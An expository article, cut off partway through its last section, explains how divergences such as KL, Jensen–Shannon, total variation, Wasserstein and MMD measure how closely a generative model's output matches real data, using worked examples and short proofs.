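# Divergences between real and generated data as measures of realism

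## What it means to compare a generative model with real data

A generative model is a computer program that produces new items, such as images, texts or sound recordings, that resemble a collection of examples. Image generators and chatbots are both built around generative models. A common way to measure how closely a model's output resembles real data is to treat real items as random draws from one probability distribution, P, and the model's outputs as random draws from another, Q. A divergence is a function that measures how far apart P and Q are. In this sense, a model is realistic to the degree that its outputs look like draws from P. If a suitable divergence between P and Q is exactly zero, no observer can do better than chance at telling generated items from real ones.

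### Distributions and draws

A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers, usually three colour intensities for each pixel (Holderrieth and Erives, 2025, *An Introduction to Flow Matching and Diffusion Models*). Even a picture of 28 by 28 pixels, each either black or white, can take $2^{784}$ forms, or roughly $10^{236}$. A probability distribution over these pictures gives each one a number that is zero or more, and the numbers add up to 1. Most of the pictures look like static, and a distribution that describes handwritten digits would put nearly all its probability on the tiny share that a person could read as a digit.

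We use a distribution rather than a single ideal picture because, as Holderrieth and Erives point out, there is no one best image of a dog. Many images would do, some better than others, and a distribution can represent that whole spread. It also gives a probability to any event, meaning any set of items. For example, the probability of "the picture shows a dog" is the total probability of all the pictures that show one.

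A language model treats a text as a finite sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary of tens of thousands. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, interprets the probability of a passage as its relative frequency among all passages of the same length in the language. Under this interpretation, an ungrammatical sentence has a low but nonzero probability, because people do write such sentences.

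Sampling from a distribution means picking an item at random with the probabilities that the distribution gives. Draws are independent when the outcome of one carries no information about the others, as with successive rolls of a die. Theorists usually assume that a dataset consists of independent draws from P, but this is only roughly true. Aboulalaâ describes how engineers join Wikipedia articles into one long stream and cut it into blocks of, say, 4,096 tokens. Two blocks from the same article share a subject, so the first carries information about the second. Forty shots of the same beach in a photo collection are not independent either.

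### How a model defines Q

Nobody writes Q down as a list. Q is whatever distribution the outputs follow when the program runs over and over. A language model builds a text one token at a time: a neural network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary, given the tokens so far, and the program draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole text is then the product of the probabilities at each step:

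$$Q(w_1, \dots, w_T) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} Q(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

Suppose "the" has probability 0.1 as an opening word, "dog" has 0.02 after "the", and "barked" has 0.05 after "the dog". A text then opens with "the dog barked" with probability 0.1 × 0.02 × 0.05, or one in ten thousand.

*If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (Tewari, 2025) compares families of generative models by where randomness enters. A generative adversarial network (GAN) draws a list of random numbers once at the start, and a trained network turns that list into a picture. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps, often adding some fresh randomness at each step. In both cases, Q is the distribution of the pictures the model produces.

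So a person can have unlimited samples from Q, as with a GAN, and still have no practical way to compute the probability of any given picture. Tewari recounts a result by Kearns and colleagues about a certain class of simple circuits fed with random bits. An efficient algorithm can learn to generate the circuits' outputs, but under a standard assumption in complexity theory, no efficient algorithm can compute the probabilities of those outputs. The gap is therefore not just a shortcoming of current software. A measure of realism that works from samples alone applies to many more models than one that needs Q as a formula.

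Q also depends on how the program samples. Under greedy decoding, where the program always takes the most probable next token, Q puts all its probability on a single text for each prompt. If the program instead draws only from the fifty most probable tokens at each step, any text with a token outside the top fifty at its step has probability zero. The same trained network can therefore yield quite different Qs, so a claim about a model's realism is incomplete without the sampling settings. Each prompt also has its own Q, and the matching P is the distribution of real items that fit the prompt.

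### What P stands for

P, usually called the ground-truth distribution, is an idealisation rather than something found in nature, and someone has to define it by choosing a reference. Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, considers an item realistic if it is a plausible draw from a distribution that captures how the data came about. Theis gives the example of a digit from MNIST, a standard collection of small images of handwritten numerals. The digit is realistic if P is the distribution of MNIST digits but not if P is a distribution over natural images, and both judgements are correct.

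The reference can be as broad as all photographs or as narrow as one person's letters. A model that writes flawless newspaper English may be realistic when compared with newspapers but very unrealistic when compared with a particular novelist's work. Researchers can also construct a reference. For one experiment in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, Blau and Michaeli (2017) mixed 54,000 MNIST digits with 5,400 blank images. Under that P, a blank image counts as realistic, and a realistic model should produce one in about every eleven samples.

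Results with human judges also depend on the reference. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025) concludes that how photorealistic people judge today's image generators to be depends partly on which real images the experimenters include.

The training set is only a sample from P. Aboulalaâ complains that accounts of language models often use the same letter for three different objects: the unknown distribution of the language, the empirical distribution of the corpus, and the model. The empirical distribution gives equal probability to every item in the corpus and zero to everything else, so a program that sampled from it could only repeat those items. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) instead describes developers' goal as generating new examples that appear to come from the same underlying distribution, which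 is generally unknown. For real photographs, then, researchers can only estimate the divergence between P and Q from samples.

A theory of generation can define novelty and validity without P, but it needs P to say that a model produces something too often or too rarely. Tewari observes that common definitions of generative AI share several features, none of which refers to probability, and describes a non-probabilistic alternative due to Kleinberg and Mullainathan. In their game, an adversary picks a hidden, infinite set of valid items and reveals its members one by one. After each, a learner must produce an item that the adversary has not yet shown. The learner succeeds if, from some point on, everything it produces belongs to the set. The game has no distribution, so no item in the set is more typical than another, and in the basic version a learner still succeeds if it only produces items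 from a small part of the set.

### A model that never draws a bird

A small example makes this concrete. Suppose that real pictures show only cats, dogs and birds, and that a model has learned the first two and missed the third:

| | Cat | Dog | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real pictures (P) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Model (Q) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Suppose also that the model's dog pictures follow exactly the same distribution as real dog pictures, and likewise for cats. Then every picture it produces could have been a real one. Its only fault is in the proportions, because about 25 in every hundred real pictures show birds and none of the generated ones do.

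A viewer has nothing to object to in a single generated picture of a dog, but should grow suspicious after seeing twenty generated pictures without a bird. If a quarter of real pictures show birds, twenty independent real draws all miss them with probability $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.003. Hamdi and Gündüz (2026) write in *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination* that when realism is defined by comparing distributions, it is a property of the ensemble, and it makes no sense to ask whether one particular image is realistic.

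### What a divergence is

A divergence $D$ takes two distributions and returns a number. It satisfies two conditions:

- $D(P, Q) \geq 0$ for every P and Q.
- $D(P, Q) = 0$ whenever $P = Q$.

A strict divergence also satisfies the converse: if $D(P, Q) = 0$, then $P = Q$.

Many textbooks include strictness in the definition of a divergence, but Blau and Michaeli require only the two looser conditions. A function that returns zero for every pair of distributions meets their definition. So does the gap between the two distributions' shares of cats. In the example both shares are 0.5, so this function returns zero even though the model has lost every bird, which is its only error. The gap between the shares of birds would return 0.25, but it would return zero for a model that got the share of birds right and replaced some cats with dogs. Any score that uses only some features of the data can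 miss differences in this way, so a zero from such a score does not establish that P and Q are equal.

Under either definition, a divergence need not be a metric. Its value may change when P and Q are swapped, and it may violate the triangle inequality, so the divergence between P and Q may be larger than the sum of the divergences through a third distribution. Different divergences also don't share a common scale, so a value of 0.3 under one may not be comparable to 0.3 under another. The exception is zero, which means that the two distributions are the same under every strict divergence.

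### Beauty, truth and usefulness

Realism in this sense is easily confused with other qualities, such as beauty. If P covers all photographs, it includes blurred ones and ones with a thumb over the lens, so a model that produces only attractive, well-lit pictures has a Q that differs from P, and a strict divergence penalises it. Part of the literature calls realism "perceptual quality", which sounds like a matter of taste. Theis is explicit that the definition is normative. It concerns how an idealised observer would judge, and the hope is that human perception roughly agrees because people face a similar task.

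Realism is also separate from truth. Aboulalaâ stresses that high probability means typical, not correct. A language model's basic training objective does not refer to the world. If P is the distribution of what people write, it includes their mistakes. A model with Q equal to P would therefore repeat a popular misconception exactly as often as people do, and correcting it would make the model less realistic.

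Chatbot developers mostly want the second kind of model. Tewari describes the usual sequence, in which developers train the model first on a large body of text, then on pairs of instructions and responses, and then on human feedback. They use the later phases to make answers helpful rather than to copy the original text faithfully, so they can deliberately move Q away from the first P. One could choose a new reference, such as the answers a careful expert would give, and measure realism against that. But the choice of P would then already depend on a judgement about what makes a good answer, and the divergence would add nothing to that judgement.

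### Where the idea came from

Statisticians have discussed divergences between distributions since the 1940s. Hamdi and Gündüz trace the idea of matching distributions in data compression to early work on distribution-preserving quantization, which stores a signal in fewer bits while keeping its statistical distribution.

Machine learning took up the idea on a large scale through adversarial training. In *Generative Adversarial Nets*, Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) trained a generator, which produces items, against a discriminator, which estimates the probability that an item came from the real data. They proved that, with no limit on what either network can represent, the contest has a unique solution, at which Q equals P and the discriminator outputs one half for every item. The proof shows that, against the best possible discriminator, the generator's objective is a strict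 divergence between P and Q plus arithmetic constants. Actual networks are limited and training alternates between them imperfectly, so the theorem describes an ideal. To illustrate samples from a good model of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Goodfellow (2017) used real ImageNet photographs in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, because no model could yet produce adequate ones.

At a computer vision conference in 2018, Blau and Michaeli defined the perceptual quality of an image restoration algorithm, which removes noise or blur, as the divergence between the distribution of its outputs and that of natural images, with lower values better. Researchers in the field had begun to run tests in which people guess whether a picture is real or the output of an algorithm. Blau and Michaeli related the divergence to the best success rate that any guesser could reach in such a test, which falls to 50%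 when the two distributions are identical. They left open which divergence best matches human perception.

Theis stated in 2024 that if a divergence is zero, instances of Q are indistinguishable from instances of P, and realism is perfect. The same paper argues that most applications don't need such a strict standard. It corresponds to an ideal observer with unlimited examples, while people usually see one picture or a few, so Theis proposed scores for single items and small batches instead. *The Rate-Distortion-Perception Trade-Off with Algorithmic Realism* (2025), which builds a theory of compression on such scores, proves that for extremely large batches its requirement becomes equivalent to matching the distributions.

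## The main divergences and what each one penalises

The model that never draws a bird produces cats, dogs and birds in proportions 0.5, 0.5 and 0, whereas the real proportions are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Depending on the divergence, this error measures anywhere from 0.125 to infinity. *Data, Numbers, and Geometry* (2026), a set of tutorials, notes that there are few robust ways to compare two distributions over high-dimensional data, and that the same ones recur throughout the literature. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the Jensen–Shannon divergence and total variation compare the probabilities that P and Q give to the same item. The Wasserstein distance and maximum mean discrepancy can also take into account how close different items are.

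### The Kullback–Leibler divergence

The KL divergence from P to Q is the average, over real items, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

Items with $P(x)=0$ contribute nothing to the sum. The result is in bits with base-2 logarithms and in nats with natural logarithms (1 bit is about 0.693 nats). For continuous data, an integral replaces the sum and densities replace the probabilities.

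Data compression gives the number a plain meaning. An efficient code spends $-\log_2 p$ bits on an item of probability $p$, so a code built for P spends 1 bit on "cat" and 2 bits each on "dog" and "bird". The model's pictures are half cats and half dogs, and this code spends 1.5 bits on each of them on average. A code built for Q would spend only 1. The wasted half bit is the divergence from Q to P:

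$$\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) = 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.5} + 0.5\log_2\frac{0.5}{0.25} = 0.5 \text{ bit}.$$

In the other direction, a code built for Q has no codeword for "bird", although a quarter of the real pictures show a bird. The term for "bird" is $0.25\log_2(0.25/0)$, so $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)$ is infinite.

Both directions are strict. The proof uses the fact that $\ln u \le u - 1$, with equality only at $u = 1$. Setting $u = Q(x)/P(x)$ and averaging over P gives

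$$-\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{x:\,P(x)>0} P(x)\ln\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)} \;\le \sum_{x:\,P(x)>0} \big(Q(x) - P(x)\big) \;\le\; 0.$$

The divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only if $Q(x) = P(x)$ for every item.

### Total variation and Jensen–Shannon

Total variation (TV) is the largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to any one event, which equals half the sum of the gaps over single items:

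$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) = \max_A |P(A) - Q(A)| = \tfrac12\sum_x |P(x) - Q(x)|.$$

In the example, "the picture shows a bird" has probability 0.25 under P and 0 under Q. No event has a larger gap, so the total variation (TV) is 0.25. TV is symmetric and strict, and it reaches its maximum of 1 when P and Q never produce the same item. It also determines the best success rate any observer can reach at telling real items from generated ones.

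The Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares P and Q with their even mixture, $M = (P+Q)/2$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,M).$$

Here M gives 0.5 to cats, 0.375 to dogs and 0.125 to birds. The two KL terms are about 0.104 and 0.208 bit, and their average is 0.156 bit. Since M gives some probability to everything that P or Q can produce, the result is never infinite. Its maximum is 1 bit.

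Suppose that someone flips a fair coin and shows a real picture on heads and a generated one on tails. JS is the average amount of information that the picture gives about the result. A cat gives none, a dog makes tails twice as likely as heads, and a bird reveals the result with certainty. The average over all pictures is 0.156 bit. JS is strict because both KL terms are zero only if P and Q each equal M. Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016) note in *f-GAN* that JS is also the divergence in Goodfellow and colleagues' theorem on adversarial training, where it is doubled and log 4 is subtracted.

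Published values are not always comparable because conventions vary. *Hilbert Space Embeddings and Metrics on Probability Measures* (Sriperumbudur, Gretton and colleagues, 2009) defines total variation as twice the quantity above, and some papers omit the factors of ½ from the JS formula.

### The f-divergence family

All of these are f-divergences. Nowozin and colleagues define the family as

$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x Q(x)\, f\!\left(\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}\right),$$

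where $f$ is a convex function, one whose graph never bends downwards, with $f(1)=0$. Writing $u$ for the ratio $P(x)/Q(x)$, each choice of $f$ sets a price for each value of the ratio. The extremes are the most telling. If the model never produces an item, the ratio is infinite, and the item's term is $P(x)$ times the limit of $f(u)/u$ as $u$ grows. If an item never occurs in reality, the ratio is zero and the term is $Q(x)f(0)$. This gives a cost per unit of probability for each type of error:

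| Divergence | $f(u)$ | Real items the model never produces | Generated items that never occur in reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL(P‖Q) | $u\log u$ | infinite | 0 |
| KL(Q‖P) | $-\log u$ | 0 | infinite |
| JS | $\tfrac12\left[u\log u-(u+1)\log\tfrac{u+1}{2}\right]$ | ½ bit | ½ bit |
| TV | $\tfrac12\lvert u-1\rvert$ | ½ | ½ |

An error with a zero in the table still adds to the divergence indirectly, because probabilities add up to 1 and any probability missing in one place reappears in another. Under KL(Q‖P), the missing birds add nothing themselves, and the entire half bit comes from the surplus dogs.

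Not every divergence in the family is strict. The function $f(u) = u - 1$ meets the definition but gives a divergence of zero for every pair of distributions, because the sum of $P(x) - Q(x)$ is always zero. For the divergence to be strict, $f$ must have a bend or a kink at $u = 1$, so that ratios above and below 1 cannot cancel. All four functions in the table have such a bend or kink.

### Missing categories, implausible outputs and models that are too simple

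KL penalises different faults in its two directions because, as the table shows, each direction becomes infinite for a different fault. Suppose a model omits 1% of the real data, measured by probability, and reproduces the rest in proportion. KL(P‖Q) is then infinite, while KL(Q‖P) is only $\log_2(1/0.99)$, or about 0.015 bit. Even if the model omits half of the real data, KL(Q‖P) is only 1 bit. If a model instead matches P except that 1% of its pictures are meaningless smudges, KL(P‖Q) is about 0.015 bit and KL(Q‖P) is infinite.

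KL(P‖Q) can stay low even when nearly all of the output is bad. Theis, van den Oord and Bethge (2015), in *A note on the evaluation of generative models*, describe a mixture that draws from a good model 1% of the time and from a poor one, such as white noise, the other 99%. The mixture gives every real image at least a hundredth of the probability that the good model gives it, so its average log-probability on real images falls by at most log 100, or 4.61 nats. Even for 32-by-32-pixel images, two models can differ by thousands of nats, so this drop is small by comparison.

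This matters because KL(P‖Q) is what the most common training method minimises. In maximum likelihood training, developers adjust a model to raise the average of $\log Q(x)$ over real data. Since

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\log P(x) - \sum_x P(x)\log Q(x)$$

and the first sum does not depend on the model, raising that average is the same as lowering the divergence, apart from the difference between P and the training sample.

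If the model can represent P exactly, the direction of the KL divergence makes no difference to the ideal result, because both directions have their only minimum at Q = P. The choice matters when the model is too simple to do so. Suppose that photographs in a collection can have five brightness levels, and that 60% are at level 1 and 40% at level 5. The model can only produce an unbroken run of levels, each equally often. Minimising KL(P‖Q) makes it use all five levels, because the divergence is infinite unless the run includes both ends, and 60% of its pictures then have a brightness that no real photograph has. Minimising KL(Q‖P) puts every picture at level 1, since the divergence is infinite if the run includes any of levels 2 to 4, and is lower for level 1 alone than for level 5 alone.

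| | All five levels equally | Level 1 only |
|---|---|---|
| KL(P‖Q) | 1.35 bits | infinite |
| KL(Q‖P) | infinite | 0.74 bit |
| JS | 0.40 bit | 0.24 bit |
| TV | 0.6 | 0.4 |

JS and TV favour the single level here. Theis and colleagues found a similar pattern when they fitted a single round Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) to data with several clusters. Minimising KL(P‖Q) spread the Gaussian over regions with no data, while minimising JS made it fit one cluster well and miss other parts of the data.

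Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, concludes that maximum likelihood is the wrong objective when the only aim is natural-looking samples, and that KL(Q‖P) would be the ideal one. The argument assumes that a person judges each sample by how surprising it is, measured as $-\log P(x)$, and that people have learned P accurately. Average surprise alone would be a poor objective, however. A model that draws only cats scores 1 bit, which is better than the 1.5 bits that real pictures average. Huszár therefore subtracts the entropy of Q, a measure of the variety of its outputs, which gives KL(Q‖P). The real distribution then scores 0, the birdless model 0.5 and the all-cats model 1. But the argument about how people judge a sample supports only the surprise term, because a person looking at one picture can't check the variety that the entropy term enforces.

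Huszár concedes that KL(Q‖P) is impractical to minimise, because it requires the value of $P(x)$ for each generated item and developers have only samples from P. He proposes a weighted JS divergence instead, in which P has weight $\pi$ in the mixture and Q has weight $1-\pi$. After rescaling, this divergence approaches KL(P‖Q) as $\pi$ goes to 0 and KL(Q‖P) as $\pi$ goes to 1, so a developer can set $\pi$ to choose a compromise between the two.

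Sampling settings can shift the balance after training. Limiting a language model to its fifty most probable tokens usually makes its text more plausible, but KL(P‖Q) becomes infinite if people ever write a token outside the fifty.

### The Wasserstein distance

No f-divergence takes account of how similar two items are. If the model drew foxes instead of dogs, or static instead of dogs, an f-divergence would give the same value, provided that neither ever occurs in the real data. The Wasserstein distance starts from a distance $d(x,y)$ between items. Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models*, explain it with two piles of dirt: it is the lowest cost of moving one pile until it has the shape of the other, which is why people also call it the earth mover's distance. Formally,

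$$W(P,Q) = \min_{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\gamma}\,[\,d(x,y)\,],$$

where $\gamma$ ranges over all plans that pair real items with generated ones while preserving the proportions of both. (This is the most common version, Wasserstein-1. Others raise the distances to a power.)

In the example, the optimal plan moves the 0.25 of probability on birds to dogs. If all three categories lie at distance 1 from each other, the Wasserstein distance is 0.25. It always equals TV when all distances are 1. If birds lie at distance 3 from both cats and dogs, the Wasserstein distance rises to 0.75 while TV stays at 0.25.

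The Wasserstein distance also reverses the ranking of the brightness models. Measured in levels, the model that uses all five is 0.8 from P, while the model that uses only level 1 is 1.6 from P, because 40% of the probability has to move four levels. Most pictures from the five-level model have a brightness that never occurs under P, but they add little to the distance because their brightness is close to one that does occur.

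The Wasserstein distance is strict as long as $d$ is zero only between identical items. How well it measures realism also depends on $d$. The distance between lists of pixel values, the obvious choice for images, matches human vision poorly. Theis and colleagues took crops of small photographs, shifted them by a few pixels and looked for the closest match among the original crops. For some crops, a shift of only two pixels, which people barely notice, made a different picture the closest match. Developers can instead measure distance in a feature space, but if two different pictures have the same features, the distance between them is zero and the Wasserstein distance is no longer strict.

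### Maximum mean discrepancy

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) uses a kernel, a function $k(x,y)$ that scores how similar two items are. A kernel also has to be positive definite, which means that it can be written as the inner product of two feature vectors, $k(x,y) = \phi(x)\cdot\phi(y)$. MMD is the distance between the average feature vector of real items and the average feature vector of generated ones. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, show that its square needs only the kernel:

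$$\mathrm{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}\,k(x,x') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(x,y) + \mathbb{E}\,k(y,y'),$$

where $x$ and $x'$ are independent real items and $y$ and $y'$ are independent generated ones. The formula compares the similarity within each group with the similarity between the groups.

One possible kernel is 1 for two pictures of the same category and 0 otherwise. Two real pictures share a category with probability $0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.375$, two generated ones with probability 0.5, and a real and a generated picture with probability 0.375. The squared MMD is therefore $0.375 - 0.75 + 0.5 = 0.125$. For this kernel, it equals the sum of the squared differences between the category probabilities, $\sum_x (P(x)-Q(x))^2$.

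Whether MMD is strict depends on the kernel. Researchers call a kernel characteristic if MMD is zero only when P equals Q, and Sriperumbudur and colleagues give simple examples of kernels that fail:

- If $k(x,y)$ is a constant, MMD is zero for every pair of distributions.
- If $k(x,y) = x\cdot y$, MMD is the distance between the two means and misses every other difference.
- If $k(x,y) = (1 + x\cdot y)^2$, MMD compares only the means and covariances.

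The last kernel compares only means and covariances, so it cannot distinguish a variable that is $1$ or $-1$ with equal probability from one that is $0$ three quarters of the time and otherwise $2$ or $-2$ with equal probability. Both have mean 0 and variance 1. The widely used Fréchet Inception Distance also compares only means and covariances, in its case those of features that a neural network computes from the images.

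The Gaussian kernel, $k(x,y) = \exp(-\|x-y\|^2/2\sigma^2)$, is characteristic. More generally, Sriperumbudur and colleagues prove that a bounded, continuous kernel that depends only on $x - y$ is characteristic exactly when the support of its Fourier transform is the whole space. Roughly, this means the MMD is sensitive to differences between distributions at every frequency, though the sensitivity may be very weak at some frequencies. For a broad class of kernels and any positive threshold, they also construct clearly different distributions whose MMD is below that threshold, by making them differ only at very high frequencies. A small MMD is therefore weaker evidence of similarity than it looks, even with a characteristic kernel.

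The matching kernel from the example is characteristic when there are three categories, but it fails for continuous data. Two draws from continuous distributions almost never match, so all three averages in the formula are zero, whatever P and Q are. Theis lists the open choice of features as a drawback of using MMD to measure realism.

### Two points a distance apart

The divergences differ most when P and Q have no items in common. Suppose P always produces the number 0 and Q always produces a number $t > 0$. KL is infinite in both directions, because each distribution gives probability zero to what the other produces. TV is 1, because the event "the number is 0" is certain under P and impossible under Q. JS is 1 bit, because one draw is enough to tell which distribution it came from. None of these values changes with $t$, so a model that is off by a millionth scores as badly as one that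 is off by a million. The Wasserstein distance is $t$, so it does distinguish the two models.

A common form shared by TV, Wasserstein and MMD helps to explain the difference. Each is the largest gap that any test function $g$ from some permitted class $\mathcal{G}$ can show between its average on real items and its average on generated ones:

$$\sup_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \big|\,\mathbb{E}_P\,g(x) - \mathbb{E}_Q\,g(x)\,\big|.$$

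For TV, the class contains every function with values between 0 and 1. Such a function can equal 1 at the point 0 and 0 at the point $t$ however close the two points are, so the gap is always 1. For Wasserstein, the values of $g$ at two points can differ by at most the distance between them. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) works through the case $t = 10$, where the maximum of $g(0) - g(10)$ is 10. For MMD with a Gaussian kernel, the class contains only smooth functions of limited size, and the squared MMD is $2 - 2\exp(-t^2/2\sigma^2)$. With $\sigma = 1$, this is about 0.01 at $t = 0.1$, 0.79 at $t = 1$ and almost exactly 2, its maximum, at $t = 10$. *Kernel distances between distributions for generative models* (Arbel, Bińkowski and colleagues, 2019) describes this as partial credit for nearby points, which the traditional choices lack.

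Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou (2017), in *Wasserstein GAN*, argue that this is similar to the usual situation with images. Real and generated pictures may each occupy a thin surface in the space of all possible pixel values, and two such surfaces barely intersect. KL is then infinite and JS is at or near its maximum, so developers can't use either to find which small change would improve the model. Developers of earlier models often kept KL finite by adding random noise to the output. In one case the paper cites, the best amount was about 0.1 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, enough to make the pictures visibly worse. Researchers then reported KL-type scores for the model with noise but displayed samples without it, so the scores and the pictures in effect described two different distributions Q.

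Arjovsky and colleagues conclude that KL, JS and TV are not sensible training objectives in this setting, but their values are still correct. An ideal observer can always tell a point at 0 from a point at one millionth, so TV is rightly 1. For a person who cannot perceive so small a shift, a measure that stays near zero would be more useful.

### Pinsker's inequality

Some divergences bound others. Pinsker's inequality, with KL in nats, states that

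$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q) \le \sqrt{\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)}.$$

Since TV is symmetric, the same bound holds with KL(Q‖P). In the example, KL(Q‖P) is 0.5 bits, or 0.347 nats. Half of that is 0.173, and its square root is 0.416, which is above the actual TV of 0.25. KL(P‖Q) is infinite, so the bound it gives is valid but uninformative.

A KL divergence close to zero in either direction thus guarantees a TV close to zero. The converse does not hold. If one in a million of the model's pictures is a smudge that could never occur in the real data, and the model is otherwise perfect, TV is one millionth but KL(Q‖P) is infinite. The inequality gives no information once KL reaches 2 nats, because the bound is then at least 1 and TV never exceeds 1. This makes it useless for image models with KL divergences in the hundreds or thousands of nats.

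Arjovsky and colleagues prove a related ordering for sequences of models, assuming the space of items is compact (roughly, closed and bounded, as with pixel values between 0 and 1). If KL in either direction shrinks to zero, so do TV and JS, which always shrink to zero together. If TV and JS shrink to zero, so does the Wasserstein distance. The converse of this last step is false, because in the two-point example the Wasserstein distance goes to zero as $t$ shrinks, while TV stays at 1.

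### Agreement at zero and disagreement elsewhere

Strict divergences all agree on whether a model is perfect, but nothing in their definition makes them agree on the order of imperfect ones. Compare the birdless model with a second one that draws all three animals but too few cats, in proportions 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4:

| | No birds (0.5, 0.5, 0) | Too few cats (0.2, 0.4, 0.4) | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|
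| KL(P‖Q) | infinite | 0.32 bit | too few cats |
| KL(Q‖P) | 0.50 bit | 0.28 bit | too few cats |
| JS | 0.156 bit | 0.073 bit | too few cats |
| TV | 0.25 | 0.30 | no birds |
| Wasserstein, all distances 1 | 0.25 | 0.30 | no birds |
| Squared MMD, matching kernel | 0.125 | 0.135 | no birds |

TV penalises the second model, which has too few cats, more heavily because it adds up the gaps between probabilities, and this model has more probability in the wrong place. The KL and JS divergences penalise the model with missing birds more heavily because they depend heavily on ratios, and its ratio for birds is more extreme than any in the second model. The Wasserstein ranking changes with the distances between classes. If birds lie at distance 3 from cats and dogs, the value is 0.75 for the model with missing birds and 0.60 for the model with too few cats, so the latter ranks as closer to the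 real data.

Nowozin and colleagues fitted single Gaussians to a mixture of Gaussians, using a different divergence as the objective each time, and then scored every fitted model on every divergence. On each divergence, the best model was the one trained with it. For example, the model fitted with KL(P‖Q) scored 0.281 on that divergence, where lower is better, and the model fitted with KL(Q‖P) scored 0.352. On KL(Q‖P), the same two models scored 0.342 and 0.241. The ranking of these models therefore depends as much on the choice of score as on the models. Bischoff and colleagues compared models of decision-making and of medical X-rays, and also found that different distances can give different results on the same samples. They recommend using several distances that complement each other.

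The intended use can sometimes determine which divergence to choose. Theis and colleagues point out that a compression program needs to give enough probability to every plausible image, which KL(P‖Q) enforces. Some kinds of image reconstruction, such as filling a hole in a photograph, may need only one plausible result, so a model that leaves out most of the alternatives can still be adequate.

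## Why zero divergence means that no observer can tell the two apart

The proof that zero divergence makes real and generated items indistinguishable is short and starts from a test that Blau and Michaeli describe. Someone flips a fair coin out of the observer's sight. The observer sees a draw from P on heads or from Q on tails, then guesses which distribution it came from. Any rule, person or program that guesses this way is a distinguisher. In the proof, a distinguisher may know P and Q exactly and compute for as long as it needs.

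### The best possible success rate

Consider a distinguisher that always gives the same answer for the same item. Its success rate depends only on the set $A$ of items that it calls real. On heads it is right with probability $P(A)$, and on tails with probability $1-Q(A)$. Each happens half the time, so the success rate is

$$\tfrac12 P(A) + \tfrac12\big(1-Q(A)\big) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\big(P(A)-Q(A)\big).$$

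The largest value that $P(A)-Q(A)$ can take is the total variation distance, TV. (The definition of TV uses the absolute difference, but replacing $A$ with its complement only flips the sign, so the maximum is the same.) The best success rate is therefore

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

Guessing at random on some items doesn't help a distinguisher. Its success rate is then an average of the success rates of rules that always give the same answer for the same item, and an average can't exceed the highest of them.

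The best rule is to answer "real" whenever the item is more probable under P than under Q. For the model that never draws a bird, it works out as follows:

| | Cat | Dog | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin lands heads and the real picture shows this | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Coin lands tails and the generated picture shows this | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Best guess | either | generated | real |
| Probability of an error | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |

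The errors add up to 0.375, so the best success rate is 62.5%. The formula gives the same number, since TV is 0.25 here.

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) derives the formula from the errors instead. For each item, the best distinguisher picks the likelier source and is wrong whenever the item came from the other one. Its total error is half the overlap between the two distributions, $\sum_x \min\{P(x),Q(x)\}$. A better algorithm can bring the error down to this level but no further. An observer can be right every time only if the TV is 1, which means that no item can come from both sources.

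Guessing is right 50% of the time only because the coin that chooses between real and generated items is fair. If a share $w_1$ of the items is real and a share $w_2$ is generated, the lowest possible error is $\tfrac12 - \tfrac12\sum_x |w_1P(x)-w_2Q(x)|$ (*Generalized Bhattacharyya and Chernoff upper bounds on Bayes error using quasi-arithmetic means*, 2014). If nine in ten pictures are real, an observer who always answers "real" is right 90% of the time. In the animal example, nobody can do better by looking at the pictures, because even a dog, which the model draws twice as often as it should, is 4.5 times as likely to be real as generated.

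### From zero divergence to a coin toss

If a strict divergence between P and Q is zero, then P equals Q by the definition of strictness. It follows that $P(A)=Q(A)$ for every set $A$, so every distinguisher has a success rate of exactly ½. This holds for any strict divergence, since each is zero only when P equals Q.

Conversely, if no observer can beat 50%, TV is zero, so P equals Q and every divergence between them is zero. This requires that the observer can use any rule, since an observer with limited computing power may be unable to beat 50% even when P and Q differ.

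A small but nonzero divergence limits an observer's success rate only for some choices of divergence. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.02 nats keeps TV at or below 0.1 and the success rate at or below 55%. *Uncertainty in Authorship* (2025) uses this inequality to argue that AI-written text becomes undetectable as its KL divergence from human text vanishes. A small Wasserstein distance gives no such guarantee, as the example of two points a millionth apart shows.

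### Several items from the same source

Now suppose the coin picks a source once and the observer sees $n$ independent items from it. The same formula applies, with the distributions of whole batches of $n$ items in place of P and Q.

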